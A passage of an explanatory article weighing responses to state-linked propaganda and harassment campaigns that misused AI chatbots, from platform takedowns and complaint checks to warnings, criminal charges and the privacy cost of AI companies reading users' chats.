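| Checking complaints better | False reports against critics | Delays for people with genuine complaints |
| Criminal charges | Named staff | Officers in China are out of reach |

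Removing social media accounts does more direct damage to a propaganda campaign than banning a chatbot user, because people can no longer read the accounts' posts. Platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within days, by the user's own count. X also appears to have removed the accounts behind "Tech and Tariffs" before OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI says X acted independently. Replacement accounts start without followers, but this matters much less to someone sending threats.

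Platforms don't need an AI company's records to look for AI-run accounts. Olejnik suggested that investigators could detect small local models by how consistently they stay in character. If that works on a real platform, it would help find operators whom AI companies can't ban because they run their own models.

Shared leads are useful because each company sees a different part of an operation. Meta could see who managed the Facebook Pages behind "No Bell", while OpenAI could see that the same user was writing articles for African news sites. After Meta's tip, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account, and Meta banned the Pages. Neither company could take down the articles, which belonged to the news sites.

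Warnings can help even if investigators don't know the victim's name. The Chinese operators who allegedly posed as US immigration officials needed the dissident to believe them. A public notice explaining that such officials don't police political speech, with a number to call, might have made the threat less effective. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued similar alerts about fake lawyers who targeted scam victims, according to OpenAI's February report. OpenAI hasn't said whether it warned Teacher Li, Hui Bo or anyone else before it published.

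Platforms could counter mass complaints, the tactic that seems to have worked best, by handling complaints better. They could have a person review the case when thousands of complaints arrive about one user, and check whether the complainers had provoked the replies they were reporting. They could also give less weight to complaints from new accounts. But people who see real abuse also complain in large numbers, sometimes from new accounts, and they would wait longer for help. These changes would still protect more than one man, since Anthropic caught the operator in the Syrian case planning mass complaints against Uyghur journalists.

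Unlike bans, criminal charges name the people responsible, but the officers the United States charged in 2023 haven't appeared in court. Charges would have more effect on helpers living abroad or on officers who wanted to travel.

Complaint checks and warnings look like more promising ways to counter the harassment of dissidents than further bans on chatbot users, because they work whether the operator wrote the message with ChatGPT, with DeepSeek or by hand.

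### Should companies read users' chats?

OpenAI learned everything it did from this account by reading what a user had typed into a private conversation. Many people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages or their employers, and wouldn't expect an investigator to read what they wrote. A company that looks for state propagandists does so without a warrant and decides for itself who counts as one. Emily Bender objected to OpenAI's earlier threat reports partly because of this lack of constraint. The company may then pass its findings to a government, as Bot Mutiny says OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian cases of October 2026.

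Even good detection software could flag many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million users run covert operations, and the software flags 99 percent of them but also 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 operators and about 100,000 innocent users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be an operator.

OpenAI responds that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than single conversations, to stop abuse without disturbing everyday users. The arithmetic supports this approach. If investigators waited for a second warning sign with the same error rates, and the two signs were unrelated, about 980 operators and 100 innocent users would still be flagged. Real warning signs are seldom unrelated, so the improvement would be smaller, but it could still be large.

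However, a company can find patterns only if it keeps records and connects them. In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic argues that companies need to retain data to identify misuse. It reports that state-linked researchers have abused arrangements under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. It also describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, which turned up about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but someone had to examine the work to find that out.

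Third parties have an interest in privacy too. The February user's reports contained information about dissidents, who never agreed to share it with the Chinese police or OpenAI. OpenAI also published the names of several targets and described the smears against them. Similarly, the customers whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude had not chosen to use Anthropic.

The objection is a weak defence of this user, who asked for help with a campaign of intimidation on a service that doesn't operate in China, but a much stronger argument for limits on the whole system. OpenAI could publish how many accounts its investigators read in a year, how many of those belonged to innocent people, how long it keeps the records and when it gives them to a government. An outside auditor could check the figures without seeing the chats. OpenAI's threat reports describe the users it caught but give none of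 these numbers.
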